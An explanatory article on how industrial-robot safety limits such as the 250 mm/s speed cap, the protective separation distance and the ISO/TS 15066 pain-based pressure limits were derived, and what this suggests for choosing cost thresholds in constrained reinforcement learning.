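# How numeric safety limits for industrial robots were derived, and what this teaches about specifying costs for AI

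## What a numeric safety limit is, and what a cost function is

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that moves along three or more axes and does factory work such as welding, painting, assembly and stacking pallets. Many of these arms are strong and fast enough to injure someone, so the standards for them contain numeric safety limits, which are maximum values for quantities such as speed, force or failure rate. Researchers who train AI systems by trial and error also have to express concerns about people getting hurt as numbers, and they can do this with a cost function. A cost function is a rule that assigns a number to each unsafe state or action of a learning system, usually with a limit on the total cost the system may accumulate.

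### Harm, hazard and risk

The vocabulary of machine safety comes from ISO 12100, the general standard on designing safe machinery. The current edition dates from 2010, and a draft replacement, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), has gone through two rounds of voting and is due out in April 2027. The draft defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a combination of the probability that harm will occur and its severity. Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) quotes nearly the same definitions from the older edition, so at least these three terms are stable.

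Suppose a robot arm swings a metal part over a workbench. The moving part is the hazard, even when no one is near. A worker who reaches across the bench is in what the standard calls a hazardous situation. The harm would be a broken finger. The risk depends on how often people reach in, how likely the part is to hit them when they do, and how badly it would hurt them.

Risk assessment is the procedure for working through such cases. The designer first defines the limits of the machine, meaning its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The designer then lists the hazards and estimates the severity and probability of harm from each. In the last step, risk evaluation, the designer decides whether the risk needs further reduction.

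That decision needs a stopping point, so the draft adds the term "tolerable risk", defined as the level of risk that people accept in a given context based on the "current values of society". A note to the definition describes it differently, as usually the level at which further feasible measures or spending would no longer reduce the risk significantly. Neither description gives a number, and the two can set different levels. Society might reject a risk that engineers have no practical way to lower, or accept one that they could lower cheaply.

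ISO 12100 also defines harm narrowly, leaving out damage to property, domestic animals and the environment. The entry for *harm* (2013) in Electropedia, the online dictionary of electrical terms, includes property and the environment. A designer who follows ISO 12100 counts only injuries to people, which makes harm easier to measure.

ISO 12100 is a type-A standard, which gives concepts and methods for all machinery. Most of the numeric limits are in the two more specific types. Type-B standards each cover one aspect of safety, such as safety distances or surface temperature, across many machines. Type-C standards each cover one kind of machine in detail and take precedence where they differ from the other types. The type-C standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218.

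### Who writes the standards, and what a vote settles

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. Its technical committee 299, Robotics, is responsible for ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. ISO lists 33 participating and 10 observing members for the committee, and the Swedish Institute for Standards is its secretariat. Expert working groups draft the standards, with working group 3 handling industrial safety and working group 8 handling data on what the human body can bear. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots was convenor of working group 3 when the current edition appeared, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Each country contributes its views through its own committee, which in the UK belongs to BSI, the British standards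 body. BSI's *Robotics* (2025) adopts Part 2 of the standard with text identical to ISO's.

The introduction to Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), gives two lists of groups with a stake in robot safety. The first includes robot manufacturers, health and safety bodies, and integrators (the firms that build a robot into a working installation). The second includes others whom the level of safety can affect: employers, maintenance firms, and workers (the people a robot arm might hit) and their unions. All of these groups had the chance to take part in the drafting.

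ISO works by consensus, which has a precise meaning in its procedures. ISO/IEC (2026), the rulebook that ISO shares with its electrical counterpart, the IEC, defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take account of all views and reconcile conflicting arguments. It need not end in unanimity. The committee's leadership judges whether consensus exists and whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. Objectors have a right to be heard and can appeal, but they hold no veto. (The 2026 rules are the current ones; the robot standards passed under earlier editions.)

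Once the committee agrees on a draft, the national bodies have twelve weeks to vote on it at the enquiry stage. If the draft then needs technical changes, they usually vote for another six weeks on a final version. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and votes against without technical reasons do not count. If the 33 participating members of the robotics committee were the only voters and none abstained, 22 votes in favour would meet the first condition, but the draft would need 25 to pass because no more than eight members could vote against it.

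A national body votes on all 223 pages of Part 2 of the current robot standard as a whole, and it may not make a yes vote conditional on the committee changing a figure. A published number has therefore been through comment and a ballot, which is some evidence that experts found it workable. It is weak evidence that the number is right, because the same vote covers figures from careful experiments and figures that a few engineers thought sensible.

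### Three documents and how they relate

ISO also publishes technical specifications, which have less standing than standards. According to ISO's help pages, they cover work still under technical development, or subjects on which immediate agreement on a standard is not possible. ISO publishes them for immediate use and to gather feedback, and intends that they may later become standards. Under ISO's rules, a committee can also publish one instead of a standard when it cannot settle the technical issues in time, or when a final draft fails its vote. At a 2016 conference, Nelson Shea described a technical specification as "not quite ready for primetime", as reported in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016).

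The standard ISO 10218 came out in 2011 in two parts, Part 1 for the robot and Part 2 for the system around it. It discussed people and robots working together, but industry wanted much more guidance. ISO responded in February 2016 by publishing a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, titled *Robots and robotic devices*. Its annex set limits on contact with the human body, and its introduction warned that the values for power and force limiting were "expected to evolve in future editions".

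In February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, new editions of both parts replaced those of 2011. They took in the content of the technical specification, most of it in Part 2, because the revisers held that collaboration depends on the whole application, not just the robot. In Part 2, ISO's *Robotics*, the annex on separation distances is normative, meaning it contains requirements, while the annex on contact limits is informative, meaning it gives guidance, as it did in 2016. The main text does have its own requirements for applications that limit force. The 2016 specification still exists, and ISO has marked it for revision. *Collaborative Safety*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, gives June 2025 as the start of work on a successor about the human body's thresholds.

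### Working next to a robot

Factories traditionally kept people out of a robot's area while the robot was running. The 2016 specification described four ways to let them in. The robot can hold still while a person is in the shared space, or the person can guide the arm by hand. Most of the specification's numbers are for the other two.

Power and force limiting allows contact between a robot and a person if force and pressure stay below set limits. Those limits rely on measurements of pain onset, the load at which a feeling of pressure first becomes painful.

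Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops to keep a calculated distance from people. The aim is to prevent a moving robot from ever touching anyone, so the limit is a distance that depends on speed.

The standards set separate limits for two kinds of contact because a body part can move away in one but may be trapped in the other. In a pinch, which the standards call quasi-static contact, the robot presses slowly or steadily and may trap a hand or an arm. In an impact, which they call transient contact, the blow is brief and the body part can recoil. People can tolerate a higher load in an impact than in a pinch.

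The 2025 edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. Nelson Shea argued for this in 2016 with the example of a robot that handles a knife, which belongs behind a guard even if the robot is too weak to bruise anyone. A limit on force makes sense only together with assumptions about what is pressing against the person.

### Costs and thresholds for a learning agent

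Reinforcement learning trains an agent, here a program that chooses actions, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. Researchers usually model this mathematically as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent, the reward, and the probability of each next state. That probability depends only on the current state and the action taken.

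A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, separate from the reward, and a threshold *d* for it. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI proposed that the field adopt this as its main way of stating safety requirements. With one cost, the problem is:

```
maximise over π:   E[ r_0 + r_1 + ... + r_T ]
subject to:        E[ c_0 + c_1 + ... + c_T ] ≤ d
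```

Here π is the policy, r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t, and T is the last step. E is the expected value, meaning the average over all the ways a run could turn out by chance. A designer can add more costs, each with its own threshold.

A constraint lets the designer state the wanted result directly. The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something unsafe, but Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out beforehand what size of penalty will produce the safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to behave unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

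A made-up example shows what the formula permits. A cart carries parts across a workshop. The short route earns a reward of 10 but includes three steps on a walkway meant for people, and each of those steps has a cost of 1. The long route earns 6 and has no cost. The threshold *d* limits the expected cost per trip to 1. If the cart takes the short route on a fraction p of its trips, its expected cost is 3p and its expected reward is 6 + 4p. The constraint holds as long as p is at most one third, so the best policy is to take the short route on one trip in three, for an average reward of about 7.3. This policy complies even though each short trip has a cost of 3, three times the threshold. The cart would never use the walkway if *d* were 0 and would always use it if *d* were 3.

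In machine safety, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Expected cost combines them by multiplying the two and adding up the results. A cost of 1 per unsafe step makes every unsafe step equally severe, so crossing an empty walkway incurs the same cost as running over a foot. Such costs are the default in Safety Gym, the set of test environments that Ray and colleagues released with their paper.

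Another kind of constraint caps the probability of a bad run. If at most 5 per cent of trips may have a cost of 2 or more, the cart can take the short route on at most one trip in twenty. A constraint can also set a separate limit for each state. This is closer to a robot's force limit, which applies to each contact, so a gentle contact later in the day does not offset a hard one.

None of these forms determines *d*. Ray and colleagues call it "a human-selected hyperparameter", a setting that people fix before training starts. They argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer, and suggest that *d* should represent that point. This is very close to the note on tolerable risk in the ISO 12100 draft, and both leave somebody to find out where the point lies.

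They also respond to the criticism that constraints merely move the problem, because a badly designed cost function can produce an unsafe agent just as a badly designed reward can. They answer that designers can learn costs from human judgements, as they already do with rewards, and that a rule such as not striking people should carry over from one task to another. That seems a fair reply about the cost function, but it does not help with the threshold.

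### What to ask of any limit

A force in newtons and a threshold *d* look quite different on the page, but the same six questions apply to both.

- What harm is the limit meant to prevent? Pain, bruising and fractures call for different numbers, and an "unsafe step" may not correspond to any injury at all.
- What did anyone measure, and on whom? The answer could be volunteers in a laboratory, values from older literature, simulated objects, or nothing. The people measured may also differ from the people at risk.
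- Who chose the tolerable level? A measurement can show at what load people begin to feel pain. Whether a factory may cause that much is a further decision, and somebody made it.
- How did the level become a quantity that the machine can control? A robot's controller sets speeds and motor torques, not pain, so there is always a calculation in between, with assumptions of its own.
- How does anyone check compliance? A test with an instrument on the finished installation is stronger evidence than an average over training runs.
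- How does the number get revised? A committee can reopen a standard when new measurements arrive, provided that a record of the old derivation exists to compare them with.

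## Speed caps and separation distances

Two limits in the robot standards depend on how people move and react, not on measurements of injury. The 250 mm/s cap on a robot's speed when someone works beside it in manual mode is meant to give that person time to notice a wrong movement and stop it. The protective separation distance gives the robot time to stop before anyone reaches it.

### The 250 mm/s cap

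A technician who programs a robot by hand often has to stand within its reach and steer the arm with a teach pendant, a hand-held control box. Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, describe a factory where operators stood 25 to 50 cm from the welding nozzle while reprogramming the position of a weld. A fence around the robot can't protect someone working inside it. The worst outcome, according to *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast*, is that the arm traps the technician against a fixed object and crushes them.

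In 1986 the Robotic Industries Association published a US national standard that required every robot to have a slow-speed setting. At that setting no part of the robot could move faster than 25 cm (10 inches) per second, and no single foreseeable malfunction could push an axis above that speed. ISO proposed the same figure but applied it at the mounting flange, the plate at the end of the arm that holds the tool. This made ISO's limit looser for robots with long tools. If an arm turns about its base and the flange is 1 m out and moving at 25 cm/s, the tip of a tool that extends another 0.4 m moves at 35 cm/s.

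Helander and Karwan call the 25 cm/s limit "clearly arbitrary" and add that members of the American committee on human interfaces to robots, and of the US group advising ISO, recognised this. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, justifies the figure as a speed at which people could recognise a hazard and react to it. The literature of the time, however, documents no calculation or experiment that leads from this purpose to 25 cm/s rather than 15 or 35. The figure is round in both metric and American units, as might be expected of a number settled by judgement.

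*PRO-MIND* (2024), a paper on adapting a robot's motion to the people near it, still cites the ISO 10218-1 limit of 0.250 m/s for safe speed control.

### Reaction experiments before and after the number

Two lines of Japanese research that began before the American standard came out supported lower speeds. In experiments that Nagamachi reported from 1983 onwards, people could correct their work beside a moving arm as long as the arm went no faster than 20 cm/s. Japan's industrial safety association derived a default teaching speed of 14 cm/s from reaction times that Sugimoto and colleagues measured in 1984.

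In the Sugimoto experiment, as Helander and Karwan describe it, eleven people, most of them students, pressed a pendant button to make a robot rise. The robot moved towards them, as if they had pressed the wrong button, and they had to let go to stop it. They took 0.53 s on average to react. Adding two standard deviations, to cover slow reactions, gave 1.42 s. A robot at 14 cm/s travels 19.8 cm in that time, and a worker who wants to see the work clearly keeps their face 20 to 30 cm away. At that speed, the robot should therefore stop just short of nearly any worker who tries to stop it.

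The same calculation for 25 cm/s gives 35.5 cm, beyond the far end of that range. A worker at 30 cm would need a cap of about 21 cm/s. The calculation leaves out the distance the arm travels while braking, so 14 cm/s is less cautious than it looks. Eleven people are also too few to estimate the slowest reactions in a workforce reliably.

American researchers ran their experiments after the committee had settled on its number. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) reports a pilot study in which nine men watched a robot arm move back and forth to a target and hit a palm button when it went too far. The arm went too far three times in every 20 to 30 movements. It overran by 6 cm on average at 15 cm/s and by 10.9 cm at 45 cm/s. The men reacted in about 0.40 s at the slower speed and 0.25 s at the faster one, presumably because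 the error was easier to see when the arm moved faster. Going from 15 to 25 cm/s added only about 1.5 cm to the overrun.

This is the best experimental support for the 25 cm/s cap, but it came after the cap was set. The test also favoured the cap, because the men had practised, expected overruns and had nothing else to do, and the figures are averages. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, made the task more realistic by giving nine students and industrial workers other work to attend to and by varying the light, the noise and the place where the wrong movement began. The arm went further before they stopped it when the other task was demanding, the light was very dim, or the movement started at the edge of their vision. Beauchamp's model, which used the same viewing distance of 20 to 30 cm, led to a recommended maximum of 17 cm/s for robots without dead-man switches, which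 let a robot move only while someone holds them.

Another approach is to ask people how close they would stand. In *Estimation of Safe Distance from the Robot Arm*, Karwowski, Parsaei and colleagues (1992) ran a robot at five speeds from 10 to 50 cm/s. People chose different distances at 10 cm/s than at 20 to 40 cm/s, a range in which they saw about the same danger at every speed. Karwowski and colleagues concluded that a safe slow speed lies between 10 and 20 cm/s and that the 25 cm/s recommendation needed changing.

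Perceived danger is a doubtful basis for a limit, though, as one of Nagamachi's experiments shows. Subjects placed themselves at the closest distance they thought safe, and the median was 1.3 cm from an arm moving at 14 cm/s and 19.5 cm from one moving at 46 cm/s. The slow arm would therefore reach them in about 0.09 s and the fast one in about 0.42 s. Subjects were so much more confident near the slow arm that they left themselves less time to react to it. Helander and Karwan caution that these were students in a laboratory, who may have behaved differently from robot operators.

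| Speed | Where it comes from | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cm/s | American standard of 1986 and ISO's proposal | No documented derivation |
| 15 cm/s (6 in/s) | Draft by the US testing firm Underwriters Laboratories | Industry experience and foreign recommendations |
| 14 cm/s | Japanese guidance, as a default the operator could raise to 50 | Reaction times of eleven people |
| 17 cm/s | Beauchamp | Overrun distances with nine people |
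| 10–20 cm/s | Karwowski and colleagues | Chosen distances and perceived danger |

Every speed cap based on an experiment is lower than the one in the standard. But the experiments were small, and they all assume that the technician notices the robot moving. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) questions this assumption, because a technician absorbed in a fault may not notice the movement at all. In that case, a lower cap delays the contact and reduces its force but does not prevent it. Engineers use the relation between speed and contact force to derive separate speed limits.

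### The separation formula

Speed and separation monitoring relies on sensors to detect the person, so its formula uses human walking speed instead of human reaction time. The formula comes from the 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066. Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues at NIST, the US measurement institute, belonged to a group that helped prepare this part of the specification. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the formula is now in Annex L of ISO 10218-2.

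The protective separation distance is the shortest permissible distance between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives it as a sum of six terms:

```
S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r
```

- **S_h, human travel.** The person keeps walking until the robot has stopped. With a constant walking speed v_h, a reaction time T_r and a braking time T_s, this is v_h × (T_r + T_s).
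- **S_r, robot travel during reaction.** The sensor and controller need a moment to respond, and until then the robot continues towards the person at its speed v_r. This is v_r × T_r.
- **S_s, stopping distance.** The robot covers this distance while braking. If it slows down evenly, the distance is half of v_r × T_s.
- **C, intrusion allowance.** Part of the body can enter the sensing field before the sensor reacts. A scanner near the floor may see a person's legs while an outstretched hand is already much closer to the robot.
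- **Z_d and Z_r, position uncertainties.** The first covers the sensor's error in locating the person, and the second covers the error in the robot's own position.

*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a typical installation with three zones on the floor around the robot. The robot runs at full speed while people are in the outermost zone, slows down when someone enters the middle one and stops when someone enters the innermost. The formula gives the sizes of these zones. It assumes that the stop function works when triggered, and separate limits cover how often that function may fail.

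### A worked example

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 s, and the robot then brakes evenly over 0.3 s. The intrusion allowance is 0.2 m, and the two uncertainties total 0.1 m.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot travel during reaction | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
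| Stopping distance | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion allowance | given | 0.20 m |
| Position uncertainties | given | 0.10 m |
| **Protective separation distance** | | **1.19 m** |

More than half of the total is the person's own movement, so the distance grows quickly with delay. Each extra 0.1 s of reaction time adds 0.26 m, of which the person walks 0.16 m. *Safe physical HRI* treats the use of average speed during braking as a slight relaxation of the specification's "very conservative demands". Assuming full speed until the robot stopped would raise the example's total to 1.34 m.

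If the person runs at 3 m/s instead, human travel rises to 1.2 m and the required distance to 1.75 m. A system set for walking still triggers at 1.19 m. Even if the sensor detects the person at exactly that distance, the person and robot meet about 0.32 s later, while the robot is still moving at nearly 0.3 m/s. With no intrusion and no position error, 1.19 m would be enough for anyone moving at up to 2.35 m/s.

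### Where the approach speeds come from

The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, the general standard on where to place light curtains, scanners and other safeguards. The standard is based on EN 999, a European standard from 1998, according to *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview published by the safety-sensor maker SICK. ISO published the first edition of ISO 13855 in 2002, the second in 2010 and the third, which is the latest, on 21 November 2024.

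The 2024 edition calculates the distance as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z, where K is the approach speed and T is the overall response time. D_DS is the distance a body part can reach past the safeguard before triggering it, and Z covers supplements such as measurement tolerance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives K as 2.0 m/s for the arms and hands and 1.6 m/s for walking. If the distance calculated at 2.0 m/s exceeds 500 mm, the designer may recalculate it at 1.6 m/s but must still use at least 500 mm. If the response time is 0.3 s and the other terms are zero, the first result is 600 mm and the second is 480 mm, so the minimum distance is 500 mm. The rule makes sense if a person can cover the last half metre by reaching but has to walk any further distance.

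As evidence for the approach speeds, a note in the standard's scope says they are "time tested and proven in practical experience". The edition adds an informative annex that explains its formulae and values. The scope excludes running, jumping and falling, and a second note says that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower than the values given.

A third speed, the American hand-speed constant of 63 inches per second, has a much clearer history. It is also 1.6 m/s, so it is easy to confuse with ISO's walking speed. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, uses it in the *Machine Guarding eTool* to position safeguards on stamping presses. *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications* (Garnett, Davis and colleagues) traces it to an experiment that Löbl published in 1935. In a total of 79 trials, five men released the levers of a simulated press and reached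 for a target plate. The fastest man averaged 1.58 m/s over the path of his hand. That result, rounded up, became the highest speed a human hand was thought to reach.

Garnett (2017) notes in *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant* that American standards bodies later adopted the constant for guarding robotic systems as well. By then researchers had repeatedly measured faster hands. Garnett and colleagues used motion-capture cameras to film 60 students aged 19 to 30 reaching for the target as fast as they could. When the students reached from buttons at waist height, 95 per cent stayed below 1.51 m/s, so the old constant of 1.6 m/s holds there. When they reached from buttons at shoulder height, 95 per cent stayed below 2.83 m/s, and the old constant would have protected fewer than one in ten. Jensen and Stobbe (2016) conclude in *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators* that hand speed varies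 with the position of the buttons and the length of the reach, so it is not a constant.

The shoulder-height result is also well above ISO's 2.0 m/s for hands. It does not directly refute that value, because the subjects were young people making a practised downward movement on command. But it does show that a constant based on a handful of people and one machine arrangement may not hold for others. Löbl's levers moved horizontally, and nobody in 1935 had reason to test a button at shoulder height.

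### Too cautious or not cautious enough

Engineers responsible for making these systems productive mostly complain that the fixed speed is too cautious. The formula treats a person who stands still or walks away as if they were approaching at 1.6 m/s. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) compares a conventional controller that uses this formula with two that use the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest distance between person and robot during a stop. With the paper's settings, the conventional controller had to keep the robot still whenever someone was within about 0.49 m. In a 15,000-second simulation, the robot completed 41 laps of its task with the conventional controller and 994 with one of the new ones.

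That comparison overstates how much the fixed speed reduces the number of laps. The controller that completed 994 laps could also swerve around the person, while the conventional one could only slow down or stop on its path. Some of the gain comes from swerving, which adds a risk of hitting something else.

The specification already allows part of what the critics want, because the 1.6 m/s is a default. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) notes that it applies if the system does not monitor the person's speed. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that robots can keep working with someone about 0.2 m away if the system tracks the person continuously and calculates everywhere the person and the robot could reach. But a person can speed up after the system measures their speed, in the few tenths of a second before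 the robot stops. In the worked example, the formula requires only 0.55 m of separation from a person who is standing still. If they set off at 1.6 m/s just as the robot begins to react, they cover 0.64 m before it stops. A system that relies on measured speed therefore needs a limit on how quickly people can speed up, and somebody has to justify that number too.

A cell can also keep the 1.6 m/s figure and save space by slowing the robot. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) recorded where people walked around two working robot cells over several shifts. A large zone lets the robot move fast, but passers-by keep stepping into it and stopping the robot. A smaller zone avoids those stops but requires the robot to move more slowly. In the worked example, with the same braking strength, reducing the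 distance from 1.19 m to 1 m would limit the robot to about 0.78 m/s. In one of the real cells, Bajrami and colleagues proposed cutting the distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m while still meeting the separation requirement, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9 per cent on average. They found no other companies willing to take part, partly because any change to an approved safety concept requires a new risk assessment.

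The opposite complaint is that the speeds are not cautious enough, because the standard leaves out people who run or stumble towards the machine and people with fast hands. The reply is that a standard has to assume some speed, and that one high enough for a sprinter would make the zones too large for most workshops. Garnett and colleagues describe the usual choice of the 95th percentile as a compromise between protection and practicality. A designer who expects people to run has to account for this in the risk assessment.

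That justifies having a fixed value, but not necessarily 1.6 m/s. Experience in factories tests the whole separation distance, including the allowances for intrusion and error, and in the worked example those allowances could make up for a walking speed of up to 2.35 m/s. The assumed approach speed could therefore be too low even if there were a long record without accidents. ISO has begun drafting a standard on how to measure normal walking speed, *Basic human locomotion speed for ergonomic design*. Its summary warns that machinery not matched to the upper limit of human speed cannot stop in time for the person approaching it.

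## The pain study behind the contact limits

Under power and force limiting, a robot may touch people, so the limits have to apply to the contact itself. ISO/TS 15066 gives them for 29 points on the body, from the forehead to the calf. Each point has a maximum pressure and a maximum force for a pinch, and most also have multipliers that convert these to impact limits. The pressure limits have stronger evidence behind them than the other numbers. They come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, in which 100 volunteers pressed a button as soon as a slowly advancing probe began to hurt.

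| Entry in ISO/TS 15066 | Basis | Measurement or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure in a pinch | Pain onset in the Mainz volunteers | Measurement and modelling; the choice of percentile was a judgement |
| Force in a pinch | Literature on minor injuries | Provisional estimate |
| Multiplier of 2 for impacts | Older studies | Judgement informed by literature |
| No impact values for the head and face | Precaution | Judgement |

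### What existed before the study

*Design of workplaces with collaborative robots* (BGIA, 2009) divided the body into 15 regions and recommended limits for impact force, pinching force and pressure. BGIA, now called IFA, is the research institute of DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014), the final report on the Mainz study, quotes the criterion behind these limits. A contact could strain the skin and the tissue beneath it, but it must not cause bleeding wounds, fractures or other lasting damage to the skeleton, so the criterion did not rule out bruises.

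The institute estimated these limits from data that others had collected. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the institute searched literature and databases for injuries caused by external loads and also relied on "estimated factors". It also ran a few laboratory tests. DGUV reports that a team of experts, including manufacturers and users, agreed on the content. Schmidt (2016), in *Druckschmerzschwellenmessung*, a medical dissertation on the Mainz pilot study, writes that the limits in use until then were based on literature searches and expert opinion.

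Other fields had plenty of data on serious injuries but little on pain or bruising. Crash researchers use dummies, cadavers and animals to find the load that breaks a rib or kills a passenger. Dummies and cadavers can't report pain, and the load that breaks a bone is a poor guide to the load that leaves a bruise. Some researchers had swung pendulums at living volunteers, but they tested few people or only a few parts of the body.

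Pain research came closer. Doctors measure sensitivity to pressure with an algometer, a device that presses a probe against the body and records the force. In Japan, Yamada and colleagues used this method in 1996 to study pinching by robots. But when the Mainz researchers reviewed the literature in 2010, they found no systematic measurements across the body with a standard method. Earlier studies had used probes of different shapes, pressed on different points, and often did not control how fast the force rose. Since a smaller probe hurts at a lower force, nobody could simply combine the results into one table.

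The Fraunhofer IFF research institute in Magdeburg carried out a wider literature search for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation (KAN, 2014). The institute searched 245 databases and libraries for work published since 1945 in German or English, and assessed 1,036 papers. It found specific relations between load and injury in 100 of them, but only 37 were relevant to collaborative robots. In a later search, Fraunhofer IFF (2019) accepted only ethically approved studies on volunteers, with harm no worse than a bruise. It concluded that the literature did not contain enough data to set the limits.

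### The experiment

DGUV funded the Mainz study as project FP 317, which ran from July 2011 to October 2014. The insurers and the researchers drew up a list of points on the body that matter for safety at work, and robotics experts on the German standards committee helped revise it. They left out the eyes and the larynx because of the medical risk, women's breasts because of their sensitivity to pain, and the feet because workers wear safety shoes. The 29 points therefore don't cover every place a robot can hit a person.

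Each volunteer sat or stood while supports held the tested body part in place. An automatic algometer then pressed a square plunger, 14 by 14 mm with rounded edges and corners, against the skin at a right angle. At most points the force rose by 5 newtons per second. At the temple, the jaw muscle and the neck muscle it rose by only 2 newtons per second, because these places are more sensitive or easier to injure. Volunteers were told to press a button when the pressure became just noticeably painful, and the plunger then withdrew. Because the force rose slowly, pressing the button half a second late added at most 2.5 newtons.

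The researchers measured every point three times, usually over two days. This came to 87 presses for each man and 84 for each woman, because they did not test women on the chest muscle. They tested 57 men and 43 women aged 18 to 66, with a median age of 31.5. Forty of them worked in the metal industry, and most of the others were students or staff of the university or people they knew.

Pain thresholds varied widely from person to person. At the jaw muscle, the median was 15 N, and the middle 80% of people had thresholds between 9 and 26 N. At the pad of the non-dominant index finger, the median was 58 N, and the middle 80% fell between 35 and 102 N. Thresholds on the legs were more than twice as high as those on the head and neck. Women's thresholds were about a quarter lower than men's. Metalworkers' thresholds tended to be higher than other people's, but the difference was statistically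 significant at only six points. Age made little difference.

The volunteers were all healthy, because the researchers excluded people with diabetes, clotting disorders, chronic pain and many other conditions, as well as anyone taking painkillers or blood thinners. Some people declined to take part because they feared pain. Muttray and colleagues think this matters little, since people who work with robots are probably less anxious about a light squeeze. That is plausible but untested. They also warn against applying the results to people who are ill. Factories employ people with diabetes and people on blood thinners, but the limits make no separate provision for them.

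### How a force became a pressure

A force measured with one plunger is of limited use to a designer whose robot has a different shape. The researchers also suspected that people were reacting to the highest local pressure under the plunger rather than the total force. Some volunteers could point to where it hurt, and that spot matched the point of highest pressure.

Peak pressures were far above the average pressure. At the forehead, the median threshold of 38 N would give 20 N/cm² if spread evenly over the plunger's face of about 1.9 cm². The median peak pressure was 95 N/cm², nearly five times as much. When a flat plunger sinks into soft tissue, most of the load passes through its edges and corners.

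To find the peaks, the researchers glued a thin film with 184 pressure-sensing cells to the plunger. Each cell covered about 1 mm². For technical reasons the corners had no cells, so the team had to estimate the pressure in the very places where it tended to be highest. The calculation had five steps:

1. Smooth each cell's reading using its neighbours.
2. Multiply the readings on the rounded edge by up to 3.88, because the film there lies at an angle to the force.
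3. Extend the readings along the edges into the corners.
4. Scale all the pressures so that they add up to the force the algometer measured.
5. Take the highest value.

This made the peak pressures less reliable than the forces. The team retested 40 of the volunteers, generally a week later, half with the same examiner and half with a different one. They then calculated what share of the variation in the results reflected lasting differences between people, where 100 per cent would mean perfect agreement. Averaged over all points, the share for force was 92 per cent with the same examiner and 95 per cent with a different one. For peak pressure it was 76 and 82 per cent. The share could be much lower at individual points. At the forehead, with a different examiner, it was 88 per cent for force but only 24 per cent for peak pressure.

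Muttray and colleagues consider the peak pressures good enough for setting limits for a group, but not for judging an individual. That is reasonable for a median, because random errors largely cancel out, but less so for the 75th percentile, which ISO used, because random error widens the spread of the results and so tends to push that percentile up.

The shape of the plunger was partly an accident. The team first tried a round plunger covered with a loose sheet of film, but the film creased, the volunteers felt the folds as sharp, and the measured pain thresholds came out too low. A square plunger with the film glued on fixed the creasing, but much of the pressure then built up at its four corners. A note in ISO/TS 15066 warns that different test equipment could give different results.

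The attention to peak pressure led some companies to replace the sharp edges on their robots' tools with rounded ones after the researchers presented interim results. Rounded edges spread the load and lower the peak pressure for everyone, whatever the exact limit is.

### What the 75th percentile means

Muttray and colleagues reported the distribution of thresholds at each point but proposed no limits, writing that choosing them was the job of ISO's working group on industrial safety. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes the choice briefly: "specific pressure values were selected from the data distribution". Comparing the two tables shows which values the group selected.

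| Point on the body | 10th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Limit in ISO/TS 15066 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 55 | 95 | 125 | 130 |
| Jaw muscle | 34 | 66 | 110 | 110 |
| Breastbone | 44 | 95 | 116 | 120 |
| Abdominal muscle | 40 | 84 | 143 | 140 |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 74 | 141 | 193 | 190 |
| Thigh muscle | 67 | 125 | 246 | 250 |

*Peak pressure at pain onset in the Mainz study, and the limit for a pinch, in N/cm².*

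At all 29 points, the pressure limit in ISO/TS 15066 is the 75th percentile of the Mainz results, rounded to the nearest 10. This matches a note to the standard's table, which gives the 75th percentile as the basis for the limits.

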